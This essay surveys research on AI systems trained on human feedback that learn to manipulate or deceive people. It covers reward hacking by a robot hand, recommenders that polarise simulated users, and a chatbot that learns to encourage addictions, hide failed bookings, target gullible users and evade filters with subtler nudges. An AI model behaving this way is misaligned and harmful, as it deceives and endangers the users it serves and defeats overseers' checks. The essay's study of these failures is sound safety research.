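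probability that a person prefers clip 1 = exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂))

Equal totals give a probability of one half, and a lead of one point gives about 0.73. Training fitted the reward model to people's choices while adjusting the policy to earn higher totals from that model. About 900 comparisons, less than an hour of a person's time, were enough to teach a simulated robot to do backflips.

OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), the post that announced this work, describes a robot that was meant to pick things up but learned to hold its hand in front of an object, which looked like a grasp from the camera's view. The developers solved the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which helped the judges estimate depth.

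*When Your AIs Deceive You* attributes the failure to the judges' limited view. They watched from one angle, from which a hand in front of the object looked the same as a hand around it. Both therefore earned the same approval, and getting in front of the object was probably easier to learn. The policy had no language and needed no concept of a judge or a camera. Its behaviour counts as deception under the functional definitions because it caused a false belief that earned reward, even though it involved no statement. The case shows that a simple learner can fool people, but OpenAI published only one animation and no figures on how often this happens.

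The robot hand changed what the judges saw but not their standards, so a better view was enough to correct the problem. The contrast feed changes readers' standards by showing each ordinary story after something much worse, so a clearer view of the ordinary story would not necessarily help.

### Incentives as paths in a diagram

A causal influence diagram makes it easier to see what the hand and the newsfeed have in common. Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, build these diagrams from decision nodes for what the system chooses, utility nodes for what its training maximises, and structure nodes for everything else that matters. An arrow from one node to another means that the first directly affects the second. The newsfeed's diagram contains this path:

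choice of stories → reader's beliefs → labels

The diagram also has an arrow directly from the stories to the labels, because readers also respond to the story itself. For the robot hand, the corresponding path runs from the movement to the judge's belief about the grasp, then to the judge's preference and the reward.

Everitt and colleagues say that a system has an instrumental control incentive over some variable X if it can affect its reward by way of X. Their definition compares two expected rewards under a policy that is already the best available:

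E[U_{X_d}] ≠ E[U]

U is the reward the policy normally earns. U_{X_d} is the reward it would earn if X took the value that a different decision d would have given it, while everything else stayed the same. The incentive exists if the two rewards differ for every optimal policy.

In the worked example, the best policy is to send the contrast feed, which gives U an expected value of 15.25. If readers judged the last nineteen of the same twenty stories as they would after an ordinary opening, the expected value would be 0.05 + 19 × 0.60 = 11.45. Only the readers' state differs between the two cases, so the system has an incentive to control that state. "Instrumental" means that control of X is a means to reward, and does not imply that the system has a desire or a plan.

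Everitt and colleagues proved that a diagram allows such an incentive exactly when a path leads from the decision through X to the reward. Developers can therefore check for this possibility before training. Everitt and colleagues give the example of a recommender, where the path runs through users' opinions to their clicks. They suggest that posts that provoke strong emotions might raise the click rate because emotional users are easier to predict.

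The result requires developers to know what causes what, and it doesn't measure how strong an incentive is. If the blatant story raised the other labels from 0.60 to only 0.62, the diagram would be the same, but the contrast feed would earn 0.05 + 19 × 0.62 = 11.83, less than the plain feed. The definition also doesn't cover side effects. A feed that makes people anxious has no control incentive over their anxiety if anxiety doesn't affect the labels.

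Training on human feedback generally creates such a path. Ward, Everitt and colleagues observe in *Reward hacking from a causal perspective* that people must look at an output before rating it, so the output can influence them first. A post that stirs up its reader may get a "like" on the spot, so the incentive to influence people exists even in a single exchange, though the effect is stronger in longer ones. Giving raters an AI assistant to point out errors may make them harder to fool, but the output can still influence them before they rate it.

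Some proposals try to prevent a recommender from gaining reward by influencing users. Everitt and colleagues suggest rewarding it for the clicks that a separate model predicts instead of the clicks it actually gets. The model has to predict what users would have clicked before the recommender influenced them, which it could learn from posts shown one at a time. A newsfeed trained this way would get 0.60 for each ordinary story whatever came before it, so showing the blatant story would not increase its reward.

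Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, propose a more general method. They call part of the world delicate if it is hard to specify how it should be and easy to harm by deliberate action, and they give a person's political beliefs as a possible example. Their method scores each action as though the delicate part had developed the way it would have under some default action. With the plain feed as the default, the contrast feed scores 11.45 and the plain feed 12, so training favours the plain feed. It is hard to estimate how people would have judged stories after a feed they did not see. Beyond a single time step, experiments cannot settle this without further assumptions.

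A system without an incentive to change people may still change them by accident. Farquhar and colleagues compare a suitable delicate state to a puzzle box that opens easily when pressed in the right spots but not when someone fumbles with it. They suggest, without proof, that political beliefs may similarly resist accidental influence. Ward and colleagues add that the method does not prevent feedback loops such as echo chambers, in which people see more and more of what they already agree with.

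### What the argument needs

A learner doesn't always adopt the behaviour it has an incentive for. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) call an incentive present if the behaviour would improve the system's performance. They call it revealed if the learner would pick up the behaviour more often than chance, given enough capacity and training, and hidden if not. A learner pursues the incentive when it behaves that way. Armstrong and Trazzi's argument requires an incentive that is present and revealed, and a learner that can pursue it.

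The incentive exists only if the system's outputs can influence the people whose reactions determine its score. Suppose the company collected labels on several thousand stories once, trained a program to predict them, and never collected any more. The program could learn readers' prejudices from those labels and rate slanted stories as fair. But it could not improve its score by changing readers, because nothing it showed them could alter labels they had already given. If the company regularly adds new labels from people who have been reading the feed, the program can again improve its score by changing readers.

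Using old feedback has problems of its own. When Christiano and colleagues collected comparisons only at the start of training, the policy for the game Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points without trying to score, which led to extremely long rallies. The policy exploited gaps in the reward model without influencing anyone. Christiano and colleagues concluded that developers should gather human feedback throughout training. That corrects the reward model, but people then keep judging the outputs of a policy that is learning what they approve of.

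The system also has to find the strategy. In the worked example, the learner already had the contrast feed as an option, but a real newsfeed would have to come across it. If one feed in a thousand opens with a blatant story by chance, a service that sends a million feeds a day gets about a thousand trials a day. A newsletter with 200 subscribers might take weeks to get a handful of trials. Discovery is much more plausible for Armstrong and Trazzi's newsfeed, which has billions of users.

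Even a large service can miss the strategy if it learns by small adjustments. Suppose a mildly slanted opening story has a 0.40 chance of the unbiased label and doesn't change how readers see the rest. A feed with that opening earns 0.40 + 19 × 0.60 = 11.8, slightly less than the plain feed. Training would then move away from slanted openings and never reach the blatantly slanted one that earns more. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* lists such local optima among the reasons a system may not act on an incentive.

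Finally, the benefit of the influence has to arrive within the planning horizon. The contrast feed needs a horizon of at least four stories, counting the blatant one. The robot hand needed only one clip, because the judges' mistake and the reward for it came at the same time. Shortening the horizon therefore prevents slow manipulation better than it prevents quick tricks. Carroll and colleagues warn that a shorter horizon can even create new incentives for influence.

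*MONA (2025)* proposes a way to shorten the horizon without making the system useless at long tasks. Training counts only the reward for the present step, but that reward includes an overseer's estimate of how much the step improves future prospects. The system's foresight then comes from the overseer's judgement, not from results. On the newsfeed, a blatant opening story would get no credit from the labels on later stories, only from an editor who thought it was a good way to begin. A story that merely looked good to the editor could still get undeserved credit, but *MONA* treats this single-step reward hacking as easier to address than the multi-step kind.

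A company can also lengthen the horizon unintentionally. Suppose it runs many versions of the newsfeed, each rewarded story by story, and every month replaces the versions that earned the fewest unbiased labels with copies of those that earned the most. One version happens to habitually open with a blatant story. Its own training works against the habit, but if the habit survives until the monthly comparison, that version is likely to have more unbiased labels than the others, and the company will copy it. The company is then selecting on a month of labels, even though each version is trained on one story at a time. Krueger and colleagues found effects of this kind in simulations, where repeated selection between learners revealed incentives that ordinary short-sighted training had kept hidden. They also found that Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action, sometimes failed to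 stay short-sighted even without such selection.

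## Experiments with recommender algorithms

Researchers have tested parts of Armstrong and Trazzi's argument on simulated recommenders. These systems count as weak here because they have no language and no concept of belief. If one of them learns to change its users, the cause must be its reward and its training method. Simulation lets researchers read each user's preferences directly, which they cannot do with real people.

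### Polarising readers to earn clicks

Kasirzadeh and Evans (2023), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, use the term user tampering for a recommender that changes people's opinions or preferences as part of a policy for getting more engagement over time. They tested for it with Q-learning, a standard form of reinforcement learning. A Q-learner stores an estimate, Q(s, a), of the total future reward from taking action a in situation s. After each action, it moves that estimate towards

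r + γ × (the highest Q available in the next situation)

where r is the reward it has just received and γ, a number from 0 to 1, sets how much later rewards count. An action that earns nothing now can still get a high estimate if it leads to a situation where other actions earn a lot. Kasirzadeh and Evans set γ to 0.999, so late clicks counted almost as much as early ones.

The simulated news service offers left-wing, centrist and right-wing posts, and each session consists of 30 recommendations to one user. The recommender receives a reward of 1 for each post the user clicks and 0 for each post the user doesn't. It can observe how many posts of each type it has shown and how many the user clicked, but not the user's politics. The five users differ in how likely they are to click on each type. The "strong left" user, for example, starts with a 0.4 chance of clicking on a left-wing post and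 a 0.1 chance of clicking on a post of either other type.

Preferences change by a single rule. Each time a left-wing user sees a right-wing post, the user's chance of clicking on left-wing posts grows by 1 to 10 per cent of its current value, to a maximum of 0.75. Right-wing users respond to left-wing posts in the same way, becoming more likely to click on right-wing posts. The rule simplifies a 2018 finding by Christopher Bail and colleagues that exposure to opposing views on social media can increase political polarisation.

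With left-wing users, the trained recommender showed left-wing and centrist posts for roughly the first quarter of a session, which revealed the user's political side. In the second quarter it mostly recommended right-wing posts, although these users rarely clicked on them. It then switched to left-wing posts, which the users now clicked on more often. It did the opposite with right-wing users. The rule gave it no way to change the centrist user, and it recommended posts to that user roughly in proportion to their existing tastes. Kasirzadeh and Evans retrained the recommender several times and got the same strategy each time. The recommender also used the strategy on users who were not part of its training.

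Under the rule, eight right-wing posts raise the strong left user's chance of clicking on a left-wing post from 0.4 to about 0.61. A recommender given this user's politics at the start would get about 14.3 clicks by showing eight right-wing posts and then 22 left-wing ones, compared with 12 by showing 30 left-wing posts.

The recommender has to spend part of the session learning the user's politics, which reduces the gain. Kasirzadeh and Evans compared it with a crude alternative that recommends ten posts at random and then keeps to whichever type did best. The alternative earned similar rewards, though it also showed a few polarising posts by chance. They considered this a further reason for concern, because training kept producing the manipulative policy when a much less manipulative one was about as good. The result also suggests that a company in this position would lose little by choosing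 the less manipulative policy.

### Learners that change their own users

Krueger and colleagues studied what they call auto-induced distributional shift, a change in a system's input data that the system's own behaviour causes. A news recommender can cause it by changing which people use the service or what those people want. The shift can be welcome, as when a collision alarm prevents the crashes it predicts. It becomes a problem when a recommender meant to get better at predicting clicks instead raises its score by making people easier to predict.

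They designed two very simple tasks, which they call unit tests, to find out which training methods lead a learner to do this. One is a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which the learner plays against its own previous move, with these rewards:

| Present move | After defecting | After cooperating |
|---|---|---|
| Defect | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| Cooperate | −1 | 0 |

Defecting always earns 0.5 more immediately, but it lowers the next reward by 1. The researchers set the learner to count only the present reward, so it should defect. Cooperating is a failure in this test because the learner gives up reward now to get a better situation later, as in the earlier example of converting Bob to conspiracy theories.

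In the other test, the learner predicts two random numbers that each average zero, so the best prediction for both is zero. But if its prediction for one of them is above 0.5, the other becomes perfectly predictable on the next round. A learner fails if it predicts above 0.5, which is less accurate, to make the next round easier.

Ordinary short-sighted learners almost always passed both tests. Many failed when Krueger and colleagues added population-based training, an outer loop that works like the monthly comparison of newsfeeds described earlier. The loop regularly replaces the worst 20 per cent of learners with copies of the best 20 per cent, so it tends to copy learners that happen to cooperate. Failures were more common with larger populations and more frequent replacement.

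Without an outer loop, Q-learning failed the prisoner's dilemma test in three of five runs, even with γ set to 0. It kept cooperating 80 to 90 per cent of the time in those runs because its data were misleading. The learner usually repeated its last move, so most of its data came from cooperating after it had cooperated, which gives a reward of 0, or defecting after it had defected, which gives −0.5. It had few examples of switching moves, which would have shown that defecting gives a higher reward than cooperating in the same situation.

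The proposed remedy is context swapping, which moves each learner to a different copy of the environment after every step. If a learner gives up reward to improve its situation, the next learner gets the benefit. Context swapping reduced failures in both tests to nearly the level of ordinary learners, but cooperation still reached 20 per cent with ten learners and replacement after every step.

Krueger and colleagues then built a simulated news site in which showing users a story increases their interest in its topic, and their loyalty to the site depends on how much the top story interests them. The recommender is a small neural network that predicts clicks. With population-based training, it became accurate sooner, but users' interests changed faster and further, and the mix of users changed faster. After a few hundred steps, typically only one type of user was left. Context swapping did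 not work well in this experiment.

Population-based training produced more shift than ordinary training only in recommenders that were more than 60 per cent accurate. Below that level, it produced less. So even a learner that doesn't use language may need some skill at its task before it picks up this incentive.

### Estimating preference shifts before release

*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) proposes a way to check, before anyone uses a recommender, how it would change people's preferences. The method trains a neural network on a company's existing records of what earlier recommenders showed people and what they chose. The network learns how preferences tend to develop, then simulates how the same people's preferences would change under the new recommender. The method needs an assumption about how preferences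 lead to choices, because the records don't contain the preferences themselves.

The company also needs a standard for judging the predicted changes. Carroll and colleagues define a range of "safe shifts" around two reference points: the user's initial preferences, and how those preferences would develop under a recommender that picks items at random ("natural preference shifts"). They take the items a user chose under the new recommender and calculate how engaging the same user would have found them with each set of reference preferences. A low score means the recommender is satisfying tastes that the user probably would not otherwise have had. Adding both scores to the training objective penalises such a recommender.

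The experiment used simulated users whose preferences were points on a circle, all starting near 130 degrees. Users made more predictable choices near 80 and 270 degrees, especially near 270, and predictable users were easier to engage. Under random recommendations, most users drifted towards 80 degrees. A recommender trained for long-term engagement drove them strongly to the region where engagement was highest, and a short-sighted one did so less strongly. The table gives average engagement over a session, scored by each set of preferences.

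| Recommender | Preferences at the time | Initial preferences | Preferences under random recommendations | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Long-term | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Short-sighted, penalised | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Long-term, penalised | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

Without the penalty, the long-term recommender earned 31 per cent more engagement than the short-sighted one, but its users ended up choosing items that would have had almost no appeal to them at the start. The penalty largely prevented this. Carroll and colleagues describe the loss of engagement as slight, though it fell by about 30 per cent, from 7.49 to 5.28. The penalised version's total is also high partly because it was trained to maximise that total.

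These figures come from training and scoring with full knowledge of how the simulated users change, which no company would have. When the researchers used their learned model instead, it still ranked the penalised recommender above the unpenalised one, but it overestimated the unpenalised one's total as 7.17 when the true figure was 3.36. A company relying only on that estimate would have thought its recommender much safer than it was.

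Choosing the safe range, like choosing a baseline for measuring harm, is a value judgement, because no measurement can show which changes in a person are good. If initial preferences are the standard, a teenager's new interest in chemistry counts as a problem if it came from recommended videos, and following that standard alone would lead to the reward lock-in described earlier. Using random recommendations as the standard allows for some change, but it is not neutral either, because they reflect whatever people upload. For example, a growing taste for gambling would count as natural on a site full of gambling adverts.

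Carroll and colleagues would have preferred to ask how people's preferences would develop if people could see all the content and fully control how their preferences changed. Nobody can collect that data, so they used random recommendations as a substitute. They gave the three scores equal weight in training, another choice on which designers could reasonably differ. They present the safe range as cautious and incomplete, and expect it to penalise some harmless recommenders.

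### Are simulated users too easy to move?

In all three studies, the researchers wrote the rules by which users change. Krueger and colleagues say they built their news simulation so that shift happens, and that their result concerns how much the outer loop adds to it. Carroll and colleagues say they chose a setting in which a long-term recommender would act on its incentive to manipulate. The experiments therefore show that simple learners can find and use a way of changing people if one exists, but they can't show that real people can be changed in that way.

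Different assumptions about users can produce very different results. *Explicit User Manipulation in Reinforcement Learning Based Recommender Systems*, a master's thesis by Sparr (2022) inspired by *User Tampering*, used a deep Q-network, a Q-learner that makes its estimates with a neural network. In its simulation, posts close to a user's beliefs pull the user towards them, distant posts push the user away, and dissatisfied users leave. An agent with an ordinary reward for clicks changed beliefs only a little on average. Users clicked on 60 per cent of its recommendations, and 15 per cent of users left.

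Sparr also trained an agent that earned reward only for clicks on far-left and far-right posts. It learned to show moderate users mildly partisan posts until they were engaged, then more extreme ones, and it moved most users to one end of the spectrum or the other. Polarising these users was therefore possible, but at a click rate of 59 per cent it brought no extra clicks, so the ordinary agent's reward did little to encourage it. The ordinary agent could also have missed a strategy that would have earned more clicks, because a deep Q-network, unlike the simpler Q-learning that Kasirzadeh and Evans used, is not guaranteed to find the best policy.

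Real users may also resist a recommender's influence. *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (2025) models people who deliberately ignore some recommendations to keep their opinions from drifting. In the model, under some conditions, recommendations eventually stop having any direct effect on these users' opinions.

Real recommenders may also lack the incentive. According to *Impatient Bandits* (2025), companies commonly train a model to predict whether a user will briefly engage with an item, then show the items with the highest predictions. That gives the system no incentive to show a left-wing reader posts that the reader will ignore. But the paper also describes a recommender that counts long-term value, including how much a recommendation helps form a listening habit. This training rewards changing what people do later, which may include changes they would welcome.

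### Evidence from real platforms

Field experiments can show that a feed changes its users. Showing that a recommender has learned to manipulate them is harder, because it requires evidence that training favoured certain posts because of the change they cause. A feed that only gives people what they already like can also change their opinions as a side effect.

Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) provide the clearest recent evidence of change in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*. In summer 2023, they randomly assigned 4,965 active American users of X to its algorithmic feed or a chronological one for about seven weeks. Among people who had been using the chronological feed, switching to the algorithm increased engagement by 0.14 standard deviations and moved views on policy and current events in a conservative direction by 0.12 standard deviations. For example, those switched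 to the algorithm were 7.4 percentage points less likely to have a positive view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky. The switch had no significant effect on which party people supported or on affective polarisation (how much more warmly people feel towards their own party than towards the other).

Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect on political views. The likely reason, according to Gauthier and colleagues, is that the algorithm led some users to follow conservative activists, and users kept following the same accounts after they left the algorithmic feed. This would explain why earlier experiments on Facebook and Instagram, which replaced the algorithmic feed with a chronological one, found no political effects. However, people who choose a chronological feed may differ from other users in ways the researchers did not measure, which could account for part of the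 difference between switching the algorithm on and switching it off.

The experiment supports the simulations' assumption that a feed can change people in lasting ways, but it does not show why the algorithm promoted conservative posts. Posts in the algorithmic feed had nearly five times as many likes on average as those in the chronological feed, so ranking by popularity might be enough to explain it. Gauthier and colleagues also note that the effects may depend on the preferences of a platform's owner. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) simulates the same switch to a chronological feed and finds an average fall of 1.5 retweets per user. It measures engagement, the diversity of users' attention and how segregated users are, so it does not show whether changing their opinions helped the algorithm meet its objective.

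If platforms had learned to polarise people because polarisation increases engagement, a less polarising feed should reduce engagement. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence on this. For six months around the 2024 American election, 9,386 people used Facebook, Reddit and X with a browser extension that could change what they saw. Some kept the normal ranking, and the others got one of five alternatives, such as one that favoured posts likely to appeal to both parties. On average, the alternatives reduced affective polarisation by about 0.03 standard deviations. Daily use fell by 0.37 minutes on Facebook and 0.2 minutes on Reddit but rose by 0.32 minutes on X.

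The result on X is weak evidence against the idea that its ranking polarised these users because polarisation kept them on the site. The change in polarisation was tiny, and the extension did not affect mobile apps. Stray and colleagues expect a larger effect if a platform adopted a ranking like the extension's for everyone.

*Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) reports the experiment that comes closest to distinguishing between what a recommender learns and what users already like. A large short-video platform wanted people to go to bed earlier, so between 1 and 5 a.m. it promoted clips of celebrities telling viewers to rest. Among users randomly selected to get the reminders, late-night use rose by 14.75 per cent and overall use by 2.18 per cent. Use remained higher for weeks after the campaign ended.

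Luo and colleagues attribute this to the recommender, which had been showing some users too little celebrity content to detect that they liked it. The campaign supplied the missing data, and the recommender then showed those users more celebrity videos. Changes in its recommendations after the campaign support this explanation over simple persuasion or novelty. The recommendations kept people up at night, which the campaign was meant to prevent, but the recommender made no false statements and had no representation of sleep. That fits Klenk's indifference account of manipulation, even though, on this explanation, the users already had a taste for the videos.

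The clicks alone don't show whether the reminders revealed an existing taste for celebrity videos or helped to create one. A sharper test would randomly assign people to two versions of a recommender, one trained on immediate clicks and the other on engagement over several months. Researchers would then show both groups the same set of posts and compare their reactions. The long-term version would probably have learned to manipulate people if it had first shown them posts they tended to ignore, and their tastes had then moved towards posts that produced more engagement. None of these field experiments made that comparison.

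## Experiments with small language models trained on user approval

A chatbot can lie because it writes its own replies, whereas a recommender can only choose what to show people. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues tested what a small chatbot learns when its reward is user approval. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a large language model (LLM) from Meta with 8 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). Meta had already trained it to avoid harmful replies.

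Companies have commercial reasons to train on user approval. Users give thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings for free, and they use a chatbot more if it pleases them.

Llama-3-8B-Instruct is less clearly a weak system than a recommender, because it has learned from text how people describe beliefs and motives and can write such descriptions itself. Some of the experiments help show whether it needs this ability in order to manipulate people.

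### One round of training

Before training, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a larger model made by Anthropic, wrote about 128,000 opening situations, such as a message from someone tempted to gamble. In each round, the chatbot replies to a fresh sample of these, once or twice depending on the setting. A second language model plays the user and rates the replies from 1 to 10. The researchers take the probability pₖ that this model gives to each rating k and calculate the average:

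reward = 1 × p₁ + 2 × p₂ + … + 10 × p₁₀

The researchers then rank the conversations by reward. They give the top sixteenth a thumbs up and the bottom sixteenth a thumbs down, and discard the rest. Out of 160 conversations, ten get each label.

Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO) uses these labels to make the chatbot more likely to produce replies like the approved ones and less likely to produce ones like the others. Standard RLHF uses comparisons between two answers to the same message, whereas KTO needs only separate good and bad examples, which an app can collect whenever people react to single replies. The adjusted chatbot begins the next round, and training continues until the reward stops rising.

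Nobody writes harmful replies for the chatbot to copy. It can learn only from replies that it happens to produce.

### What the chatbot learned

The study had four settings.

| Setting | Situation | What earns a high rating | What the chatbot learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | A user wants to give in to a problem such as gambling, drinking or theft | Support for giving in | To encourage the behaviour and leave out its dangers |
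| Booking | A user wants a flight, hotel, restaurant or event booking, but the booking tool fails | A reply that doesn't mention an error | To conceal the failure |
| Advice on an action | A user is unsure whether to try something harmful for the first time | A good experience after trying it | To make the user more likely to try it |
| Politics | A user asks about a political topic | Agreement with the user's ideology | To agree, even with extreme views |

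In the first experiments, every simulated user was gameable, meaning that harmful behaviour could win their positive feedback. Harmful replies became common within a few rounds and grew more extreme as training went on. This surprised Williams and colleagues because the original model had behaved well except in some conversations about risky actions, and the highest-rated replies often contradicted its safety training. They suggest that KTO is good at finding which small changes to an acceptable reply raise its rating.

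In one therapy conversation, a pharmacist addicted to scratch cards was thinking of taking medicine from work and selling it to buy more cards. The trained chatbot called the plan clever and told her to watch the inventory so that nobody would notice. Training changed the model less in political conversations, because it already tended to agree with users.

Advice on an action works differently, because the rating depends partly on what the user does. After the chatbot's first reply, another model estimates how likely the user is to go ahead, and the simulation uses that estimate to decide at random whether the user does. Users who go ahead have a good experience, which can raise their ratings for the rest of the conversation. The reward follows a path like those in Everitt and colleagues' diagrams:

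reply → user's action → user's experience → rating

The chatbot learned to leave out the drawbacks of the action, and users took it much more often. In therapy talk and politics, it exploited wishes that users already had. Williams and colleagues call all of this "feedback gaming". They reserve "feedback tampering" for deeper, more lasting changes to users, such as to their values.

### Three ways to conceal a failed booking

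In the booking setting, the tool always returned an error, which users could not see. Users tended to give the chatbot a low rating if it told them about the error. Williams and colleagues measured three ways the chatbot avoided a low rating.

After a booking error, the chatbot could claim that the booking had succeeded, nudge the user away from booking, or stay silent about the error and carry on as if it had not yet tried to book, for example by asking for more details. Carroll (2024) gives an example of nudging in *Targeted Manipulation & Deception*, a talk about the study. A user wanted tickets for an international film festival, and the chatbot replied that reading subtitles for several films can be tiring and suggested trying a shorter film first.

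Only the claim of success requires a false statement. It is true that subtitles can be tiring, and a question about travel dates is neither true nor false. All three can still be deceptive on a functional definition, because the user goes on believing that nothing has gone wrong and the chatbot gets a better rating as a result. Kenton and colleagues explicitly count withholding information as deception. So the nudge and the silence are manipulation without a false statement, but not manipulation without deception.

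The false claim also fits the sordid stumble, because the lie is clumsy and a traveller without a ticket will eventually find out. The nudge is harder to discover, since someone who decides against the festival may never learn that the search failed.

None of the three required the chatbot to work out what users knew. Its instructions stated that users could not see error messages and would not know about an error unless the chatbot told them. The error template also added an instruction not to suggest a booking after a failure, which may have encouraged the nudge.

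Having the trained chatbot write out its reasoning before replying was enough to change how it concealed the error. It stopped making up booking information but still did not mention the error.

### Targeting 2 per cent of users

Many people who talk to a therapist about gambling want help to stop. Williams and colleagues therefore divided the therapy users into two groups. Gameable users rated the chatbot highly when it approved of the harmful behaviour, and the others rated it highly when it advised against the behaviour. The chatbot also saw notes about each user, which implied that gameable users were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot and that the others made their own decisions.

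Even when only 2 per cent of users were gameable, the chatbot learned to encourage their harmful behaviour while treating the vast majority of users appropriately. It behaved almost as harmfully towards gameable users as it did when they made up a larger share.

Some invented numbers show why training favours this. Suppose encouragement earns a rating of 9 from gameable users and 2 from others, while caution earns 3 and 8. If a fraction p of users are gameable, the average ratings are:

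- encourage everyone: 9p + 2(1 − p)
- caution everyone: 3p + 8(1 − p)
- encourage only gameable users: 9p + 8(1 − p)

A chatbot that can't tell users apart gets a higher average reward by being cautious with everyone, unless more than half of its users are gameable. If it can tell them apart, it always gets the highest average reward by manipulating only the gameable users, however few there are. When 2% of users are gameable, the average reward is 2.14 for manipulating everyone, 7.90 for being cautious with everyone and 8.02 for manipulating only the gameable users.

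Targeting gameable users raises the average by only 0.12 points over caution, but the selection step can magnify this difference. About three of every 160 users are gameable. If the chatbot encourages them, they give ratings of 9, which rank above everyone else's 8, so they account for about three of the ten thumbs up.

The researchers then changed how the chatbot could recognise gameable users, who made up half the population in these tests. In one version, the only difference in the notes was that gameable users liked red and the others liked blue. The chatbot learned to target users who liked red, and did so faster than it had learned to target users described as gullible. Williams and colleagues suggest that the word "gullible" may make a safety-trained model more careful and so slower to discover the harmful strategy.

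In another version, both groups started with identical messages, so the chatbot could identify gameable users only from how the conversation developed. It made more mistakes, behaving harmfully in 75 per cent of conversations with gameable users and 20 per cent of conversations with the others.

The colour test is the best evidence that a chatbot can target victims without a model of their minds. The chatbot needs only a feature that correlates with favourable ratings, such as a preference for red, which does not indicate whether someone is easy to persuade.

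In a blog post that shares its title with their paper, *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, the researchers argue that the number of gameable conversations probably matters more than their share of all conversations. In spring 2025, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. If one in 10,000 of them were gameable, that would be 50,000 people.

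### Safety data and filters

Williams and colleagues first tried adding safety data to every round of training, using two public collections of human judgements about harmful and harmless answers. Even when this data made up 75 per cent of the training mix, it reduced the harm only slightly.

The researchers also used a judge model, GPT-4o-mini, to filter out conversations it classified as harmful before the chatbot was trained on them. They tested the judge with a general instruction, a long list of principles, and a five-point scale with a strict cut-off. In another version, they used the removed conversations as examples of what not to do. Filtering often reduced harm, but no version worked best in every setting.

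Using a judge to filter harmful conversations out of the training data failed in therapy talk and politics, even though the judge recognised most harmful replies. The conversations it let through were much milder, but mild encouragement still earned higher ratings than none. The chatbot generalised from this difference and produced replies more extreme than any it had learned from. In therapy talk, the judge was eventually rejecting almost every conversation.

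The judge missed much of the harmful behaviour in the booking and action-advice settings, although for booking the researchers had told it that users could not see the tool's errors and that hiding an error was deception. Filtering stopped the false claims of success, but the chatbot then learned to nudge people away from booking. Carroll compares this to whack-a-mole, because each new detector removes one kind of manipulation and the incentive produces a subtler one.

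The booking result supports Armstrong and Trazzi's concern about overseers who look for lies, because the filter removed the behaviour users would have discovered anyway but left one they might never notice.

*Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) studies distortive and coercive persuasion as well as deception. It compares ways of reducing them, which also reduce persuasiveness somewhat.

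### Benchmarks and reasoning traces

Standard tests largely failed to detect the harm. Williams and colleagues used two tests of sycophancy, which check whether a model changes a quiz answer to match the user's guess and whether it praises work more when the user claims to like it, and a third test of how often the model produced toxic text. Training entirely on gameable users had little effect on the scores, and training with 2 per cent gameable users had no effect. Adding safety data made the therapy chatbot score as less sycophantic than the original model, but it still encouraged harmful behaviour.

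The likely explanation is that the test questions contain no sign of a gameable user. The harmful behaviour extended beyond the exact training situations, since the chatbot trained to advise on actions also lied about bookings. In the comments on the blog post, one of the researchers guessed that scores would be much worse if the test questions included gameable users' character traits. A developer could also check conversations like those in the training data, but outside testers usually don't have such conversations.

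The researchers also asked a trained chatbot to explain its reasoning in a hidden scratchpad before it replied. One simulated user had gone three days without methamphetamine and was thinking of taking some to stay awake at work. When the notes described him as dependent on its guidance, the chatbot planned to make the drug sound like "a necessary evil". When they described him as open to other ways of managing stress, it planned to warn him about a relapse.

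The chatbot nearly always justified harmful advice as good for the user. In an extreme case, according to the notes, thousands of doctors were certain the drug would kill the user. The chatbot still recommended the drug in 19 of 20 replies, and in one it reasoned that the doctors were wrong. Williams and colleagues call this "RL-induced motivated reasoning" (RL is reinforcement learning). *The Ends Justify the Thoughts* (Howe and Carroll, 2025) found that such reasoning grew over repeated rounds of KTO and increasingly misled a small model monitoring it.

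In a few traces, the chatbot wrote openly about exploiting a user's weaknesses. These traces may not be evidence of deceptive competence, because a model's written reasoning can differ from the process that produces its answer. The chatbot had learned the harmful behaviour without writing any reasoning. The scratchpad instructions also repeatedly pressed it to justify its goals, so it may have made up some of the motives to satisfy the request.

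### Objections to the design

The most obvious weakness is that the users were simulated. In the overspending conversations, for example, the researchers told the rating model that a gameable user "would like the chatbot to affirm their decision to overspend". The experiment shows that a chatbot can learn through training to find and exploit such a preference, but it doesn't show how many real people would reward a chatbot for indulging it.

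Williams and colleagues reply that a small minority of users would be enough. They think it plausible that some people reward agreement, judge advice before its consequences appear, or fail to notice what the chatbot has done. Others might deliberately reward harmful replies. Repeatedly training a chatbot on real people in these situations would be expensive and ethically difficult, so the researchers instead cite a study in which human judges approved wrong answers.

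They also observe that the best-known cases of chatbots encouraging vulnerable people to do serious harm occurred on some of the few platforms publicly known to train on user feedback. That is consistent with their explanation but doesn't establish the cause.

The researchers call the advice setting unrealistic because the harmful action always leads to a good experience and better ratings. A booking tool that always fails is also unrealistic. They respond that they aim to show that manipulation can emerge in plausible situations, not to estimate how often it does.

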